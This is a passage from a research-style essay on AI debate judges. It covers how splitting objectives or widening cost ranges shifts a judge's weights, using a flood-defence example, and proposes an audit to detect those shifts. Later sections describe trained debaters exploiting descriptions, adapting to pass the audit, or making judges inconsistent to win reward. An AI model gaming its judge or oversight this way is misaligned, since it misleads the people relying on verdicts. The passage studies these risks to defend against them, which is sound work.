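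The evidence for these techniques comes from simulated decision makers, described in Lahtinen and colleagues' presentation *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*. The simulated decision makers had biases of various sizes and, in half the settings, random errors as well. Lahtinen and colleagues generated 5,000 sets of options for each combination of three, five or eight attributes and two, five or eight options. The ordinary procedure chose the same option as an unbiased one in 86% of cases, while four procedures that combined the new techniques did so in 92% to 98%. The best of these needed about twice as many swaps as the others.

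These figures show that the techniques work if people have the biases the simulation assumed. *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) reports an experiment with real participants, which found that the order of the steps can change the outcome. But the simulation didn't include splitting or range insensitivity, so its percentages can't be applied to either.

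To reduce the effect of splitting, a designer could similarly try averaging the weights from a flat list and a tree, since their errors go in opposite directions in the flood example. Under the halfway rule, after the split into lives and homes, the better protection is worth about 52 million in the flat list and 31 million when cost has its own branch. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 39.7 million. Plan A wins, as it should, but only narrowly, because the two errors differ in size.

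### Correcting the weights statistically

Jacobi and Hobbs estimate the error and remove it, rather than hoping that errors cancel. Their correction needs two sets of weights from each person, one from a flat list and one from a hierarchy. With only one set, nearly even weights could come from someone who values all the objectives almost equally or from someone who stayed close to equal shares even though they value them differently.

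The rule from the flood example shows how two sets can separate these possibilities. Let *a* be the unknown pull towards equal shares. Cost is one of three items in the flat list and one of two headings in the tree, so

flat-list weight of cost = *a* × 1/3 + (1 − *a*) × considered weight

tree weight of cost = *a* × 1/2 + (1 − *a*) × considered weight.

The considered weight is the same in both lines, so subtracting the first from the second leaves *a*/6. The flood judge's answers, 0.367 and 0.450, differ by 0.083, so *a* is 0.5. Putting this back into the first line gives a considered weight of 0.40 for cost. The same calculation gives 0.35 for safety and 0.25 for nature, which matches the weights the example started from.

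The full model estimates the pull and the considered weights together, using nonlinear programming, an optimisation method. Jacobi and Hobbs found the predicted bias in the electric utility employees' weights. They then compared how plans for expanding the power system ranked under the stated and corrected weights, and assessed how much value the company would lose by relying on the stated ones. In the flood example, a judge who follows the split list loses 0.05 by choosing Plan B, which scores 0.475 under the considered weights, over Plan A, which scores 0.525.

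The correction's accuracy depends on how well its model fits the judge. It would be wrong for someone who gives rank-based points or who raises the weight of homes after remembering displaced families. In the second case, it would remove weight that the judge had good reason to add. The correction is also sensitive to small errors. In the simplified version, if a judge answers 0.43 instead of 0.45 in the tree, the estimated pull falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

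Memory could cause a similar problem. If a flood judge repeats some of the flat-list answers when weighting the tree, the two sets will look more consistent than they should, and a correction that ignores memory will remove too little of the bias. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, developed a related correction for probabilities that accounts for the pull of earlier answers as well as the pull towards equal shares. AI judges can avoid the memory problem by answering each version in a new session.

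### Fixing the list before the debate

All these methods leave the debaters free to describe the objectives. A designer can remove this freedom by having the judge, or the people the judge represents, agree on objectives, attributes and ranges before the debate. The debaters then argue about how well each plan does on the listed objectives. Plan B's debater can still mention lives and homes separately, but the judge has only one safety weight to assign.

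Whoever writes the list has to choose the attributes carefully, because people can give too much weight to an indirect measure. Marttunen and colleagues describe an experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to emissions compared with illness, the outcome emissions stood for. A flood judge should therefore compare the number of flooded homes rather than the height of the walls.

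Fixing the ranges doesn't mean ignoring options outside them. If values are linear, a plan that costs more than 140 million can have a negative score on the original scale. The 300 million plan is 160 million beyond the worst level, or four times the length of the range, so it scores −4 on cost. Even with perfect scores on safety and nature, its total is

0.40 × (−4) + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = −1.00.

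The new plan comes last, and the scores and weights for Plans A and B stay the same. The judge never has to adjust to a new range. This fails if costs become much more painful at higher levels, for instance because the town would go bankrupt, but then the new plan would score even lower.

The list also needs a structure. Hiding the parts until the judge has weighted the main objectives keeps the weight of cost stable when someone splits safety, but a stable weight can still be wrong. In the flood tree with cost on its own branch, the better protection is valued at only about 26 million instead of 35 million. The judge would therefore reject Plan B if it cost 30 million more than Plan A, even though the protection is worth more than that. Hiding the parts can also produce the asymmetry effect, because the judge can't allow for a branch's many important parts without knowing they are there.

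Hämäläinen and Alaja suggest balanced problem structuring, which in practice could mean giving each main objective a similar number of parts. This works well when the main objectives are similar in scope, but otherwise the designer has to add trivial parts to one branch or merge important ones in another. Marttunen and colleagues mention having experts assess the technical lower levels while the public weights only the main objectives. The public then has fewer questions to answer, but may not fully understand what these broad objectives cover.

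### What to leave open

A fixed list gives power to whoever writes it, and it may omit something important. Suppose the list counts the families who would need temporary housing after a flood, but omits a two-year road closure that the judge would pay 10 million to avoid. Plan B wins under this list, although Plan A would win if both counted. Plan A's debater may know about the closure, but the judge has no weight to assign to it.

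The designer could let debaters propose additional consequences without reopening the existing weights. For each proposal, the judge first decides whether the list already covers it. Homes, for example, would not qualify if the judge already counted them under safety. The judge then compares each new consequence with cost alone. Under the original flood weights, each million is worth 0.01, so avoiding a 10 million road closure gets a weight of 0.10 before rescaling. Rescaling the weights to sum to one shrinks those of cost, safety and nature by the same proportion, so the judge's trade-offs between them don't change.

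A debater can still manipulate this procedure. People's willingness to pay often changes too little with the size of a benefit, so a judge may overprice small items. A debater who adds ten minor but real consequences of the other plan, each worth 1 million but priced at 2 million, gains 10 million without repeating anything on the list. Limiting the number of additions would reduce the damage, but it could also keep the road off the list.

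How much of the list to leave open depends on how well people already know the kind of decision. A town that reviews its flood defences every few years can probably write a good list from experience. The executives in Bond and colleagues' study each named only about a third of their company's combined objectives, so for a new kind of decision, a list that one person writes in advance will probably miss several. Letting the debaters add to the list exposes the judge to more manipulation, but if they can't, the judge may never hear about the road.

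## Testing a debate for shifted weights

Better questions and a fixed list of objectives reduce a debater's influence over the judge's weights, but they don't show whether a particular verdict depended on the wording. To find out, someone has to ask the judge again in different words. Pöyhönen proposed a similar check for ordinary decision analysis. While eliciting weights, the analyst would ask extra questions about the effect of dividing an attribute, compare the answers and have the decision maker explain any inconsistencies. Real projects reported no weighting biases at the time, and Pöyhönen thought one reason was that nobody checked for them.

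The audit proposed below extends the idea to a debate. It is built from decision analysts' checks, and no debate experiment has tested it.

1. Before the debate, record the judge's weights and ask what Plan B's better protection is worth in money.
2. During the debate, log every change to the objectives, their grouping and their ranges. Note who made the change and whether it introduced a new consequence.
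3. After the last speech, but before the verdict, ask for the weights again under several descriptions. One merges the objectives that a debater split, another splits them, and a third groups them differently.
4. Work out which plan wins under each description and what price the weights put on the better protection.
5. Show the judge any conflict and ask for an explanation.
6. Report whether the verdict survives, meaning that the same plan wins under every description.

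Debate researchers already do something like the first step for factual questions. Carro and colleagues asked judges before a debate which of two statements was correct and how confident they were, then repeated both questions afterwards. Weights need more preparation, because few people have been asked for one. In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, Anderson and Clemen describe a three-stage process in which people practise the judgments using values the analyst gives them, apply the method to a familiar decision, and then turn to the real problem. The process is meant to help with biases such as the prominence effect, a tendency to favour the most important attribute more strongly when choosing than when stating trade-offs. Two managers of oyster habitats went through it and their weights appeared free of this effect, but two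 people are too few to show that the training works in general.

The first set of weights may be wrong. If the judge's briefing already lists lives and homes separately, the splitting effect may be present before the debate starts, so the auditor should test the original list the same way as the later ones. Asking judges for weights early could also commit them to an answer they gave before they understood the issue. A designer can check for this by skipping the early question for some judges and comparing their verdicts with the others'.

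Software could help with the log. Li and colleagues measure how the values in a debate drift from one speech to the next and how long each value persists. An auditor could use these measures to find the speech that introduced a new value, although they would miss a split within a single value, like the one between lives and homes. With an AI judge, the log should also cover technical failures. The audit in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) covers the judge's intermediate verdicts, whether the software could read each answer, and what it did when it couldn't. If the software replaces an unreadable answer with a default score, the judge could appear to have changed its mind.

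The judge gives the weights before the verdict because people may adjust weights to suit a conclusion. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call this the desirability of options bias. For example, a judge who has already chosen Plan B has a reason to give safety more weight if Plan B is the safer plan.

Step 4 compares winners as well as weights because a distorted weight doesn't always change the decision. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, found that a preference for the status quo affected people's weights but affected the final result much less once a structured procedure combined their answers.

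### The splitting test

Suppose the flood judge gives safety a weight of 0.342 when it is one of three items, and a total of 0.425 when the list divides it into lives and homes. Under the anchoring rule, in which people start from equal shares and adjust too little, a stated weight is

*a* × equal share + (1 − *a*) × considered weight,

where *a* is the strength of the anchoring. Safety's equal share is 1/3 before the split and 2/4 after it, and the considered weight is the same both times. The gap between the two answers is therefore

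0.083 = *a* × (2/4 − 1/3) = *a* / 6,

so *a* is 0.5. Putting this into the rule for the split list gives

considered weight = (0.425 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = (0.425 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.35.

Doing the same for the other objectives gives 0.40 for cost and 0.25 for nature, and with these weights Plan A wins.

The calculation would have produced an answer even if the rule were false, because with two unknowns and two measurements, almost any rise in the weight of safety gives some value for *a*. Suppose the judge doesn't anchor at all. The words "lives and homes" reminded them of families who would spend a year in temporary housing, and they now believe safety deserves a weight of 0.425. The measurements are the same as before, so the correction again gives 0.35. Plan A wins with that weight, but the judge actually prefers Plan B.

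The weights of the other objectives provide a partial check. Under the anchoring rule, the share of an unsplit objective drops from 1/3 to 1/4, so its weight should fall by *a*/12. All three objectives should give the same *a*. The table applies this check to four judges. Two of them give points that reflect only the order of importance, spaced either closely or widely, as in the earlier examples.

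| What the judge is doing | Safety before and after | *a* from safety | *a* from cost | *a* from nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on equal shares | 0.342, 0.425 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Learning about the families | 0.342, 0.425 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Rank only, close points | 0.333, 0.441 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Rank only, wide points | 0.286, 0.214 | −0.43 | 0.86 | −1.71 |

The check identifies both rank-only judges. Their three estimates differ widely, and a negative strength makes no sense under the rule. But the check can barely distinguish the judge who learned something from the one who anchored. Their weights for cost after the split are 0.320 and 0.325, a difference that would be too small to detect given the ordinary variation between answers.

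To distinguish these two judges better, the auditor can also split homes into houses and flats, which gives the judge no new information. The anchoring judge should now give safety a total of 0.475, because safety has three of the five equal shares. The judge who remembered the families should stay at 0.425. The auditor can also merge everything back into "safety" and see whether the judge returns to 0.342.

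For most purposes, then, the splitting test is safer for detecting a problem than for correcting the weights, because it can show that the winner changes between the two lists without any assumption about why.

### The range test

The range test compares prices instead of weights, because a consistent judge's weights ought to change when a range does. If values are linear, the price that a set of weights puts on the better protection is

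(weight of safety / weight of cost) × cost range.

Before the debate, the judge gives safety a weight of 0.35 and cost a weight of 0.40. Costs run from 100 to 140 million, a range of 40 million, so the weights imply a price of 35 million for going from the worst to the best safety level (0.35 / 0.40 × 40 million). Then a debater mentions the third plan, which costs 300 million, and the range grows to 200 million. If the judge repeats the same weights, the implied price rises to 175 million.

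The auditor asks the judge which figure they accept. A judge who accepts 35 million needs to raise the weight of cost to 0.77 for the wider range, and Plan A then wins. A judge who accepts 175 million gave the wrong weights for the narrow range, where safety should have had more than four times the weight of cost. Plan B then wins whichever range the debaters use. Some judges will reject both figures and say 60 million, which also favours Plan B because its better protection costs only 40 million extra.

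The same formula detects partial adjustment. If the judge raises the weight of cost to 0.60 and keeps safety and nature in their old proportion, the price comes to 78 million, which is less than 175 million but more than twice the price the judge gave before the debate.

The judge should name a price before seeing either figure, since people tend to stay close to numbers they have just read. The auditor can then ask for a choice, such as whether the town should pay 60 million for the better protection. Answering yes is inconsistent with valuing the protection at 35 million, and answering no is inconsistent with valuing it at 175 million. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend cross-checking weights in this way, with questions about trade-offs and prices. If the judge's price and choice disagree, the audit should record both, because neither kind of question is known to be more accurate.

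The formula isn't exact for a judge with curved values, who finds each extra million more painful than the last. But the weight of cost should still rise, and by more than it would for a judge with linear values, because the added part of the range contains the most painful millions.

In the flood debate, asking whether the protection is worth 40 million is practically the same as asking for the verdict, because the plans are equally good for wildlife. In a decision with ten objectives, one price settles only one comparison, so the auditor would have to ask about several, starting with the objectives whose ranges changed during the debate.

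### Separating a shift from noise

A judge may give different answers to the same description. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, on 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common one. The verdict never changed on about a third of the questions and was close to random on one. Yagubyan chose pairs whose responses were similar in quality, so the result is most relevant to close decisions like the one between the flood plans. Newer models may be more consistent, but an auditor would have to measure that.

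Repeating the question solves part of the problem. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, though the least stable questions needed 15. For weights, the number of repeats needed depends on how much the answers vary. Suppose one judge's weight for safety varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. The auditor then needs about six answers under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.083 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 63 to have the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.025.

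The auditor also needs a control for wording. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. A verdict could therefore change after a split only because the wording changed. To rule this out, the auditor can also test a paraphrase that keeps the same list of objectives, and count the split as a cause only if it changes verdicts more than the paraphrase does.

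However, repeating one description many times can't reveal a framing effect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge can agree with itself almost perfectly and still be strongly biased towards whichever answer comes first.

People are harder to test repeatedly, because someone who remembers giving safety a weight of 0.342 may just divide that number between lives and homes. One solution is to use different judges for each description. Carro and colleagues similarly had each person judge only one debate, so that one debate couldn't affect the judgment of another.

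Using separate judges for each description requires more people, because weights vary far more between people than within one person. If judges' weights for safety have a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a shift of 0.083 takes about 51 people per description. The test also measures only an average shift, which doesn't describe any individual, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warned about the early splitting experiments. It can show that a description tends to shift judges' weights, but not that it shifted the weights of the judge who gave the verdict.

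Asking a related question may keep a judge's memory of their original answer from affecting the test. After some debates, Carro and colleagues asked about a different claim on the same topic to see whether the judge's new belief carried over. The flood auditor could ask whether the town should spend 22 million on a warning system that provides half of Plan B's extra protection. The system is worth about 19 million under the merged list's weights and about 26 million under the split list's. A judge who approves it is therefore using something closer to the split weights, even if they repeat their original answer about safety. But this works only if the judge accepts that the system offers half the benefit.

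### False alarms after real learning

A debate is supposed to change judges' minds, so an audit that treats every change as manipulation will produce many false alarms. Suppose that in 100 debates, 30 judges change their minds because they learn of a consequence they had overlooked, and 20 do so only because of how the list is laid out. If the audit flags all 50, 30 of the alarms are false, and acting on them would discard the debates that informed the judges.

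The auditor can reduce this problem by asking what each new consequence is worth to the judge. Suppose the judge's price for the better protection rises from 37 to 52 million during a debate in which Plan B's side mentions the displaced families. The judge hadn't thought of them before and would pay 10 million to spare them the year in temporary housing. That explains 10 million of the 15 million rise. Without the unexplained 5 million, the protection is worth 47 million, which is more than the extra 40 million that Plan B costs, so Plan B still wins. If the judge would pay only 2 million to spare the families, the explained price is 39 million, and Plan B wins only because of the unexplained part of the rise.

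The auditor can't tell from the log alone which changes were legitimate. A judge may read the word "homes" and think of the families without any debater mentioning them, so the auditor has to ask the judge as well. The judge's explanation isn't fully reliable either, because a person who has just learned that their answers conflict may invent a reason for the later one, or value the families too highly to make the numbers fit.

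The judge may not resolve a conflict even after seeing it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt distinguish errors that people readily correct once they see the logic, such as judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, from biases that resist both logic and training. The resistant biases include the splitting effect and range insensitivity. Part of the difficulty is that changing either answer would remove the conflict, and logic alone can't determine which one to change. The auditor should therefore present both descriptions and both prices side by side, without calling either one the mistake.

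### Choosing the auditor

Debaters have the strongest motive to look for shifts in the judge's weights that hurt their own side. Plan A's debater, for example, will notice if the judge starts valuing protection more highly, and can request a test with the merged list. Debaters have no reason to report shifts that help them. Together, the two could catch most shifts between cost and safety, but neither would object if the judge gave nature less weight. Debaters may also request tests just to make the judge doubt a correct verdict, so a designer would probably have to limit the number of requests.

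An opponent also has to be good at recognising reframings. If Elasky and colleagues' results on coding and logic problems carry over, an opponent who is no better at this than the judge would add little to the audit.

Judges who audit themselves would need to notice that a description has affected them. In a similar task, Liu and colleagues asked people who had judged detective-story debates which of four persuasive styles a debater had used, and only 11% answered correctly. Elasky and colleagues examined a sample of coding debates in which both sides were right and an AI judge agreed after the opening statements, but reversed its verdict after the full debate. The judge tended to invent counterexamples, often through arithmetic mistakes. A judge can still answer the audit's questions, but ordinary software should do the calculations.

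A neutral system has no stake in the verdict, but if it runs on the same model as the judge, it may share the judge's blind spots. Whoever writes the alternative descriptions can also influence the result. A system that splits only cost will find more cases where Plan A wins than one that splits only safety. The designer can limit this freedom by applying the same rule to every debate. For example, the rule could require the auditor to merge each objective a debater split and to split each of the other main objectives into the same number of parts.

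The most promising arrangement is a neutral system that follows such a rule and lets each debater request one additional description. The judge answers the questions but doesn't choose them. If there are several judges, they should first answer separately. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a risk study of nuclear power plants in which experts gave individual judgments, discussed where they differed and then revised their answers if necessary, but didn't have to agree. Requiring agreement could be harmful. When Carro and colleagues had similar judges deliberate in groups, minority members who were right gave up their answers more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. That experiment concerned facts, but people might give way on values just as easily.

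### Debaters who adapt to the test

A debater who knows the audit can look for ways to influence the judge that the audit doesn't measure. If the audit allows a rise in weight whenever the log shows a new consequence, the debater can add a trivial one to every split, for example by changing "lives and homes" to "lives, homes and garden sheds". Asking the judge to price the new item makes this less effective, because sheds can't account for a rise of 15 million. The debater could also avoid splitting objectives and rely on vivid language instead.

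Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems and used the correct answers to measure progress, but kept them out of the reward. This let them see when a model was persuading its judge while its accuracy fell. Debates about values have no correct answers, but the share of verdicts that survive an audit could serve as a similar outside measure. If a debater wins more often while a smaller share of its victories survive, it has probably learned to exploit descriptions. Including this measure in the reward would make it less trustworthy, because the debater would then be learning to pass the audit.

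If the audit is left out of training, the debater is not penalized for reframing. A compromise is to train on several descriptions and keep others for testing. Kenton and colleagues had the judge model vote eight times on each exchange and rewarded the two sides according to their share of the votes. A designer could instead collect two votes under each of four descriptions. In the flood example, Plan B wins when the list splits safety in two or gives it its own heading, and Plan A wins when safety is a single item in a flat list or when cost has its own heading. If the judge votes consistently under each description, Plan B's debater gets half of the reward, whereas eight votes on the split list would have given it all of the reward.

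This also affects how the designer should treat verdicts that fail the audit. If each side gets half the reward for such a verdict, a debater with a 20% chance of winning does better by making the judge inconsistent than by arguing well. Removing these cases from training would let a debater escape cases it expects to lose, and would leave the models with no practice on close decisions.

### When the verdict changes with the description

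The simplest response is to report the verdict as unsettled and say what it depends on. For the flood plans, the report could state that the judge's weights value the better protection at 26 to 53 million, depending on how the list groups and divides the objectives, and that Plan B costs 40 million more than Plan A. Readers learn much more from this than from being told only that Plan B won. If all the values had been above 40 million, Plan B would still have won despite the shifts in the weights.

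Averaging across the descriptions to pick a winner makes sense only if there is evidence that the errors cancel out. The average depends on which descriptions the auditor included, and reporting it as a precise number hides the judge's uncertainty.

When the decision can wait, the auditor can return the trade-off to the judge, or to the people the judge is deciding for. A town council may have no opinion about whether safety deserves 0.35 or 0.425, but it can debate whether to spend another 40 million on flood protection and what it would otherwise do with the money. As in the interval method that Pöyhönen tested, the council can give a range for what the extra protection is worth, which is enough if the whole range lies above or below 40 million. A range of 30 to 50 million confirms that the decision is close, and rewording the question is unlikely to help.

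The designer needs a default for unsettled verdicts, because some decisions can't wait and a training system that needs thousands of verdicts can't consult a council about each one. The default could be the verdict under a list that everyone accepted before the debate, the cheaper plan, or the town's existing flood defences. Any of these can favour one side. If unsettled verdicts go to the cheaper plan, Plan A's debater can win just by confusing the judge. The verdict under the agreed list is harder to exploit, because new descriptions don't affect it unless they also change what the judge says about the original description. Even so, the people choosing the default should do it before they know which plans will be debated.
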